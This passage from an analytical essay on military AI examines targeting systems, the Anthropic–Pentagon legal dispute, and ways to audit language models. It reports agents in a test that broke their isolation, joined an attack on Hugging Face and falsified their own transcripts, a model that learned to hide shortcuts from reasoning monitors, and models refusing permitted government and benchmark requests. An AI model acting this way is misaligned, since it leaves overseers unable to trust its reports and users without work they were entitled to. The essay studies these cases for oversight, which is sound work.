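Checking that the target is male would remove very few of these errors, since most of the people wrongly marked were probably men. At 20 seconds each, one officer could approve all 37,000 names in about 206 hours. Spending an hour on each name would take 37,000 hours, or 37 days for 100 analysts working ten hours a day, which is substantial but not impossible for an army at war. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) suggests that such lists could be a useful starting point if enough analysts investigated every name.

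### AI targeting in the Iran war

Maven is now a permanent part of the US military's plans. On 9 March 2026 the deputy defence secretary ordered that the Maven Smart System become a programme of record, which gives it a formal place in the budget. The Pentagon has requested $2.3 billion in 2027 funding for it and a related system. CSIS estimates that Maven has about 80,000 users.

CSIS also states that the United States used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran, ten times what was possible before. Lawfare writes only that Maven "reportedly" supported the war. Maven's involvement seems well supported, but "help strike" could mean, for example, that an image model found a target, or that staff chose it months earlier and used the software only to assign an aircraft.

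Other claims rest mainly on Manson's reporting. In an interview with GZERO Media (2026), Manson said that the system could process about 1,000 targets a day before it included language models and 5,000 afterwards. Processing may include rejecting targets, so the number attacked could be lower. The military says commanders always make the final decision, but Manson thinks the speed is eroding their ability to verify or cross-check.

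The number of strikes does not by itself show that people reviewed the targets carelessly. Spending twenty seconds on each of 1,000 targets would take one person five and a half hours. Spending an hour on each would take 1,000 hours, which could be completed in a day with 42 people working at any one time. Central Command is large enough to assign that many people, but whether it did is not public. The strike on the Iranian girls' school does not show whether the review was careless either, because an outdated label could have misled a careful reviewer as well as a hurried one, and the label could have come from a list that no AI system had touched.

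Pierson, writing in January 2026, found limited doctrine on confidence scores, uncertainty, auditability or how people and machines should work together. Without such guidance, one reviewing officer might treat a score of 0.8 as strong evidence and another as a reason to look again.

### Fewer deaths per strike, more strikes

Defenders of these systems argue that they protect civilians. The IDF told the Washington Post, in a report republished by the NZ Herald, that its tools had "minimised collateral damage" and made a human-led process more accurate. This is plausible in principle, because a planner who can see recent images, civilian locations and every available weapon on one map may be more likely to notice a school or choose a smaller bomb than a tired analyst with printouts from eight systems.

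A critic in the same article replies that the IDF appeared to have raised the number of civilian casualties it would accept, and that faster targeting combined with doubtful accuracy then increased the death toll. Israel disputes that its use of AI endangers lives. One side may be measuring civilian deaths per strike and the other total civilian deaths. For example, if an army without the software carries out 100 strikes that kill two civilians each, 200 civilians die. If with the software it carries out 500 strikes that kill one civilian each, deaths per strike halve but total deaths rise to 500.

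More strikes could still save lives overall if they shortened a war or replaced artillery fire on whole neighbourhoods. But an army that makes this argument has to show that the strikes did one of these things, because a lower average death toll per strike is not enough to show that they saved lives overall.

David Omand, a former head of the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, told The National (*Israel's AI targeting of Gaza criticised for potential analytical errors*, 2024) that if things are going wrong, it is because humans have set the wrong rules, not because machines are malfunctioning. He is right that software does not decide how many civilian deaths an army will accept. But the Tornado shootdown shows that rules and software are hard to separate. People wrote the Patriot's criteria, the computer applied them as written, and the crew obeyed their rules of engagement, yet the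 missile killed two people on their own side.

Public evidence supports the claim that speed weakens review more strongly than the claim that these systems reduce total civilian harm. The Patriot inquiries document what happened when people had a minute to decide and were shown a misleading symbol. The claim of reduced harm rests mainly on statements by the armies that use the systems. Neither the inquiries nor these statements establish how carefully US or Israeli officers reviewed their targets.

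### Records that would settle it

An Israeli colonel quoted by Marijan said that he was sometimes satisfied with traceability instead of explainability, as long as he understood the critical parts of the process and could monitor it. That is a reasonable standard for a system that proposes targets, provided that the records cover the reviewers as well as the model. The data and model records described earlier would show where a proposal came from. Judging the review requires others:

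| Record | What it could show |
|---|---|
| Every proposal, including those rejected | How often people disagreed with the system |
| Time spent on each target, by everyone involved | Whether a 20-second approval followed hours of work or none |
| Images and intelligence files that reviewers opened | Whether they saw evidence beyond the score |
| Expected and actual civilian deaths for each strike | Whether harm per strike fell |
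| Number of strikes, weapons used and casualty limits | Whether total harm changed because of the software or the rules |

If these records show that officers approve 98 per cent of proposals, the system may be excellent or the officers may not be checking them. Expected civilian deaths are estimates, and the attacker may never learn the actual number, so investigators would need evidence from hospitals, witnesses and outside groups. They would also have to compare similar strikes with and without the software, in the same period and under the same casualty limits.

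Records of approval can also be incomplete when targets move after an operator approves an attack. Tan imagines a brigade that launches a swarm of drones at a formation of tanks spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered, and it is unclear whether the drones are permitted to hunt for them one by one. The log would show that an operator approved an attack on the formation, but it would also have to record which vehicles the drones attacked and why they treated each one as part of the original group.

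An army could test whether reviewers are paying attention by inserting known errors among the real proposals, with a safeguard to keep those errors from reaching a weapon. If reviewers reject 45 out of 50 false targets, their approval is useful evidence that a proposal is correct, but if they reject only five, the human check is removing just a tenth of the errors, however long each officer spends at the screen. The army could run this test every week under operational time pressure and show cleared inspectors the results without revealing anything about the model to an enemy.

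## Language models in military use

Planting known errors is a good test of reviewers who do one job, such as approving or rejecting targets, but a large language model has no single job to test this way. Developers train the model to predict the next word in enormous amounts of text, then train it further to follow instructions. The same model can then summarise a report, write code or translate an intercepted message. It can also work as an agent when connected to other software, carrying out a task in many steps without a person directing each one.

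### How the models entered service

Much of the public record comes from a lawsuit. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), US intelligence and defence agencies have used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024. In March 2025 the defence department began using Claude Gov, a set of Claude models for national security customers, through other companies' platforms. Officials cleared Anthropic for top-secret work after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 the department's AI office awarded it a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. By January 2026 Anthropic's terms for military users allowed analysis of foreign intelligence, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. In February 2026 OpenAI announced a deal with the department.

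Language models are hard to trace because suppliers disclose little about their training data. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview*, a 2025 model document, describes the data as web documents, code, images, audio and video, without naming the sources. Stanford CRFM's *Google Transparency Report*, part of an index of AI companies' disclosures, gives Google a point for naming its web crawlers and explaining how sites can opt out. A newspaper can use that information to keep its articles out of the data, but an investigator can't use it to find the page that led a model to place a bridge on the wrong river.

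The supplier also makes every later version. Engineers can't update a model like Claude the way they would ordinary software, so they train a new one to replace it. Test results for the old version are therefore only weak evidence about the new one.

The main threat to a language model's trustworthiness is its range of uses, because nobody can list everything that people will ask it to do. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, used the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts because its limits were suited to the general public and not to disease experts.

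The appeals court opinion *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (D.C. Circuit, 2026) describes how Claude could identify a military target, determine that the target meets the criteria for attack and launch a strike. Used this way, Claude would be part of an autonomous weapon and would generally need the senior reviews in Directive 3000.09, even if the same weights were also used to draft memos.

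### Who may inspect, restrict or alter the model

In autumn 2025 the department and Anthropic began discussing Claude's use on GenAI.mil, a department platform. The department wanted a contract that allowed all lawful uses. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but wanted assurances that nobody would use Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans.

Anthropic gave different reasons for the two limits. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the department that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably enough, given how serious a mistake could be. He also argued that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. Amodei presented the limits as based on knowledge of how the models fail, not as advice on running operations, and offered to help the department move to another supplier.

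According to the court's March 2026 *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction*, the department's position was that it, and not a private company, must decide which functions are safe for its AI tools. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, said Anthropic had suggested in December that officials could call it in real time to request an exception to one of its limits. A commander could hardly accept that mid-operation. Michael also objected that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) links this to press reports about the capture of Venezuela's president in January. Amodei told the department that Anthropic had no objection to that use.

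On 24 February 2026 Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to allow all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would declare the company a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile, since one treats the company as a danger and the other as essential. Anthropic refused. On 27 February Trump told every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth announced that he was designating Anthropic a supply-chain risk and barred military contractors from doing any business with it. The formal designation followed on 3 March.

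The California court's findings show how the two sides actually shared control of a model in use:

| Power | Anthropic | The department |
|---|---|---|
| Inspect | Cannot see the department's prompts, or the risk scores that a monitoring tool assigns to them | Tests each version's answers before approving it, as do the cloud providers |
| Restrict | Trains some limits into the weights; sets contract terms but has no technical means of enforcing them | Can choose another supplier |
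| Alter | Cannot access, change or shut down a model in use; trains every replacement | Decides whether to approve a replacement |

These findings rest largely on Anthropic's evidence, which the government did not rebut. They undercut Michael's warning that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a war. The government later dropped that argument and said instead that the danger was a "poisoned" future version. This is a real risk, but every supplier of a closed model poses it, and the government conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other black box.

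The department has a better case against the limits that Anthropic trains into the model's weights, because changing the contract does not remove them. According to the D.C. Circuit, such restrictions had stopped Claude from performing tasks for government users more than once. The department could find many of these refusals by testing each version on its own work before approving it. Anthropic's better argument is about reliability, since a supplier that has seen its model fail may know of weaknesses that the buyer's tests miss. The buyer would benefit more, though, from seeing the error rates as well as the prohibition.

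### Two courts and two laws

The department designated Anthropic under two different laws, and Anthropic challenged each in a different court.

| | California district court, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252, a defence procurement law | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Source of the risk | An "adversary" who may sabotage or subvert a system | "Any person" who may "manipulate" a product |
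| Must the motive be hostile? | Yes | No |
| Control of the model | Anthropic cannot reach models in use | Anthropic shapes each new version |
| Free speech | The government unlawfully retaliated against a critic | The department acted because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Result | Designation set aside | Designation upheld, 2–1 |

The rulings conflict less about supply-chain risk than their outcomes suggest. The D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with the other court's conclusions under the narrower law. When Anthropic said it had no remote "kill switch", the appeals judges replied that the department could not use AI systems "trapped in amber" and would need new versions. The courts disagree much more directly about the government's motive. The California court noted that Michael emailed Amodei the day after the formal designation to say they were "very close" to a deal. The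 email is odd because Michael had just called the company an unacceptable threat to national security.

Judge Henderson, who dissented from the D.C. ruling, thought "manipulate" should cover only deceptive and subversive acts, not the open enforcement of contract terms. She warned that Anthropic's replacement would also have to accept the secretary's demands or risk a designation. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) also criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words pointed to a different kind of threat. The majority's worry about judges managing wartime supplies is still serious. In an earlier order quoted by the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court weighed that prospect against a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company.

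On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). On 20 November Morse predicted that the full court would probably agree (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). There was no public sign of a decision by early December, so the designation under the 2018 law appears to remain in force.

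In *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, Nguyen and Horowitz discuss what NSPM-11's bar on unapproved supplier changes leaves open. Nguyen asks whether the company, the executive, the courts or Congress should decide what a system may lawfully do, and he favours a larger role for Congress. That seems right for surveillance, which concerns citizens' rights, but testers, rather than legislators or judges, have to establish whether a model can recognise a target reliably.

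### Does written reasoning show the real reasons?

Many current language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer, and testers can sometimes read it to learn why a model gave an answer. A model produces text one word at a time, and each word depends on those before it, so the written reasoning can affect the answer. This makes it more promising than heat maps or Shapley values, which a separate method produces afterwards. But the weights also process the question directly, and the written reasoning may leave out some of what influenced the answer.

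One way to measure faithfulness is to add a hint to the request and check whether the model's reasoning mentions it. Suppose a model labels a vehicle as a lorry, then labels it as a rocket launcher when the request adds that a colonel thinks it is one. If the reasoning mentions only the wheels and the shape of the load, it has left out the colonel's opinion, which changed the answer. Anthropic researchers ran such tests in 2025 using multiple-choice questions. When a hint had changed the answer, the company's Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25 per cent of the time on average, and the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 39 per cent. Both models are now old, so the figures are a poor guide to current ones, but a buyer can use the same test.

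Researchers also cut the reasoning short or insert a mistake, then check whether the final answer changes. If it stays the same, the model probably did not depend on that part of the reasoning. Sometimes the answer contradicts the reasoning even without interference. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a Google study of how models handle easy questions, reports 132 failures on simple text procedures, mostly by small models. In 42 of these, the model worked out the correct result step by step and then gave a different final answer.

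Training can make a model's written reasoning less faithful. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's reasoning. Shortcuts that the model openly discussed fell by 61 per cent, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. Someone who monitored only the reasoning might have concluded that the problem was mostly solved. Google gives this as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

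A defence ministry could cause the same problem through a contract. If it rejects models whose reasoning mentions breaking rules, suppliers have a motive to train models not to mention it, which is easier than changing the behaviour. The ministry would do better to ask suppliers whether any training rewarded or penalised the reasoning, and to require the results of hint tests on military tasks.

### Looking inside the network

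Researchers can also study the network's internal activity. Single neurons in a language model usually respond to many unrelated things, so researchers train a second network to break the activity down into a combination of "features", only a few of which are active at once. They work out what a feature represents from the texts that activate it, then turn it up or down and see how the model's output changes. In 2024 Anthropic's researchers found a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in one version of Claude, and when they turned it up far enough, the model's responses identified it as the bridge.

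Experiments like this show what a feature causes, which a heat map cannot do. They can also show that a model's explanation of its own working is false. In 2025 Anthropic's researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One route through the network estimated the sum, and another worked out its last digit. When asked how it had done the calculation, the model described the school method of carrying the one. It had probably learned that explanation from text about arithmetic, while training had produced a different method of calculating.

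These tools still fall far short of explaining a military agent. The 2025 work gave a satisfying account of about a quarter of the prompts tested. Even a prompt of a few dozen words could take hours to analyse. The tracing also used a simplified replacement for parts of the model, which might work differently from the original. Better tools may have improved on these results since. But if an inspector searches for a hidden trigger and finds none, the second network may have missed it. The inspector also needs access to the weights, which a customer who uses the model through a supplier's servers does not have.

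### What 1,300 transcripts could show

The most useful record of an agent's behaviour is its transcript, which contains what the model wrote, the actions it took and the results. In July 2026 OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, describes what outsiders could learn from the records. Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. They had about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' full written reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged.

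| Question | What the records showed | What stayed unclear |
|---|---|---|
| What happened? | About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another communicated, and about 700 joined the attack | Exact times of most actions, which the researchers had to estimate |
| Why did they do it? | They mainly wanted to learn how the test was scored, often because their own tasks were impossible | How training had produced this behaviour, which was outside the agreed scope |
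| Who organised it? | One agent assigned work to many others, some of which delegated it further | What agents said on other channels, probably a small share of the total |
| Would they do it again? | Agents joined although they recognised that the attack was outside their task | How the main model would act in other situations, because OpenAI had locked it away and nobody could question it |

The transcripts showed far more about the agents' motives than the Tempe investigators could learn about why Uber's software classified a pedestrian as a vehicle, because the agents had written openly about what they were doing and why. If training had penalised such statements, as in Google's accident, the transcripts might have shown the same actions but much less about the motives.

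The system under investigation had also tampered with the records, a problem that crash investigators rarely face. In about 7 per cent of the transcripts, agents had falsified some entries about their own actions, on the mistaken assumption that the scoring system would check the transcripts to see how they had solved their tasks. The falsified entries that the researchers found were small experiments and easy to spot, but the researchers could not rule out that other agents had edited their logs without being detected. An army that fields agents should therefore use separate software to record their actions in a place the agents cannot access.

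Logs can mislead investigators about where a statement came from even when nobody has falsified them. Romanchuk and Bondar (2026), in *Semantic Laundering in AI Agent Architectures*, point out that when one model queries another for a judgement, common software records the reply the same way as a sensor reading. An investigator might then mistake another model's guess that a vehicle is a launcher for an observation.

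The volume of text caused further problems. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the words and word fragments that a model processes. A million tokens is roughly 750,000 words, or about 50 hours of reading at 250 words a minute, so one person would need more than 30 working years to read 1,300 transcripts of that length. The researchers had to delegate most of the reading to AI agents, which made errors, in one case missing a large amount of data. These reading agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the incident, and tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reading about.

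OpenAI could also redact non-public information, and it limited the report to thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. METR states that OpenAI removed nothing else important to its conclusions, except where the report notes it. METR acknowledges considering whether its report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future. A reader commenting on the version posted to LessWrong, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, argued that companies should have to give investigators the access and editorial independence that the NTSB has. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants full investigations to examine whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour, work that could take weeks or months. A defence ministry should secure this kind of access in its contract,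 because otherwise it would depend on the supplier's goodwill after an accident.

### Why 97 per cent can mislead

A transcript records one run of a language model, and the next run may go differently. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same question can get a right answer once and a wrong one later. *Humanity's First Exam* measures how often this happens. It contains 544 questions that most people find easy, such as counting how many coffee mugs in a picture are not steaming, grouped into 136 families of four closely related questions. Kelly and colleagues asked each of 18 models every question six times.

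The usual score is the share of single answers that are correct. The stricter score is the chance that a model answers all four questions in a family correctly four times each, or 16 correct answers in all. Suppose a model makes only one mistake in the 24 answers it gives to a family:

```
single-try accuracy                 = 23/24            = 96%
chance that 4 answers, drawn from
  the 6 to each question, are right = 1 × 1 × 1 × 5/15 = 33%
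```

The fraction 5/15 is there because, of the 15 ways to draw four answers from six, only five avoid the wrong one. These are the results for the five best models:

| Model | Single try | All 16 correct | All 16, mathematics and rule-following | All 16, vision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% | 98.3% | 90.2% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 86.9% | 96.0% | 81.7% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% | 97.5% | 77.3% |
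| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 83.4% | 92.5% | 73.9% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% | 97.5% | 69.9% |

Single-try accuracy ranges from 96 to 98 per cent, while the stricter score, which requires every answer to be right, averages 86 per cent. The second and third models differ by half a percentage point on single tries but by more than four points on vision under the stricter score.

Average accuracy also does not show whether a model's errors are random or repeated on the same questions. If a model with 97 per cent accuracy made its errors at random, it would get 16 answers in a row right only 61 per cent of the time. The best models do better because some of their errors fall on the same questions every time. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model never got right and half from questions that it got right only sometimes. Asking three times and taking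 the majority answer would cut a random error rate of 3 per cent to about 0.3 per cent, but it would not help with questions that the model always gets wrong, so a unit has to identify those in advance and give them to a person.

People may guess wrongly which questions those are. People were most accurate on vision, where the models did worst, and had more trouble with logical deduction, which the models almost always got right. An officer who sees a model solve a hard logistics problem may therefore trust it too readily to count the trucks in a photograph. Visual mistakes made up 73 per cent of all wrong answers, with miscounted objects alone making up 23 per cent. Partly hidden objects were a recurring cause. Longer reasoning barely helped with vision. Reducing Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort lowered its strict score by 42 points in mathematics and rule-following, but by only 3 points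 in vision.

Many of the errors would also be hard for a busy reviewer to notice. In 40 per cent of the cases that Kelly and colleagues examined, the answer was off by one or had a single wrong element. In 8 per cent of wrong answers, the model answered a familiar version of the question or accepted a false premise. A planner who changes one clause in a standard order could get a plan for the usual order, written as fluently as a correct one.

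The benchmark probably overstates how often models fail in everyday work, because it includes only questions that had made at least one model fail. It tests ordinary versions of the models without tools, not military versions, and another language model graded the answers. It also counts refusals as failures. Only Anthropic's models refused questions, with Claude Opus 5.5 refusing on 1.6 per cent of attempts and Claude Fable 5.2 on 0.6 per cent. Since the questions were harmless, these refusals give some support to the Pentagon's complaint about built-in limits, though Claude Gov may behave differently.

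Averages are even less useful in war, because an enemy can make a model's worst cases common, as in the earlier example of netting on vehicles. A military buyer can write 200 questions from its own work, with four versions of each, and ask each version six times. Software can collect the 4,800 answers quickly enough to repeat the test for every new version of the model. The buyer should set a limit for the worst category of question as well as for the average, and should not use the model for work in any category where it fails.
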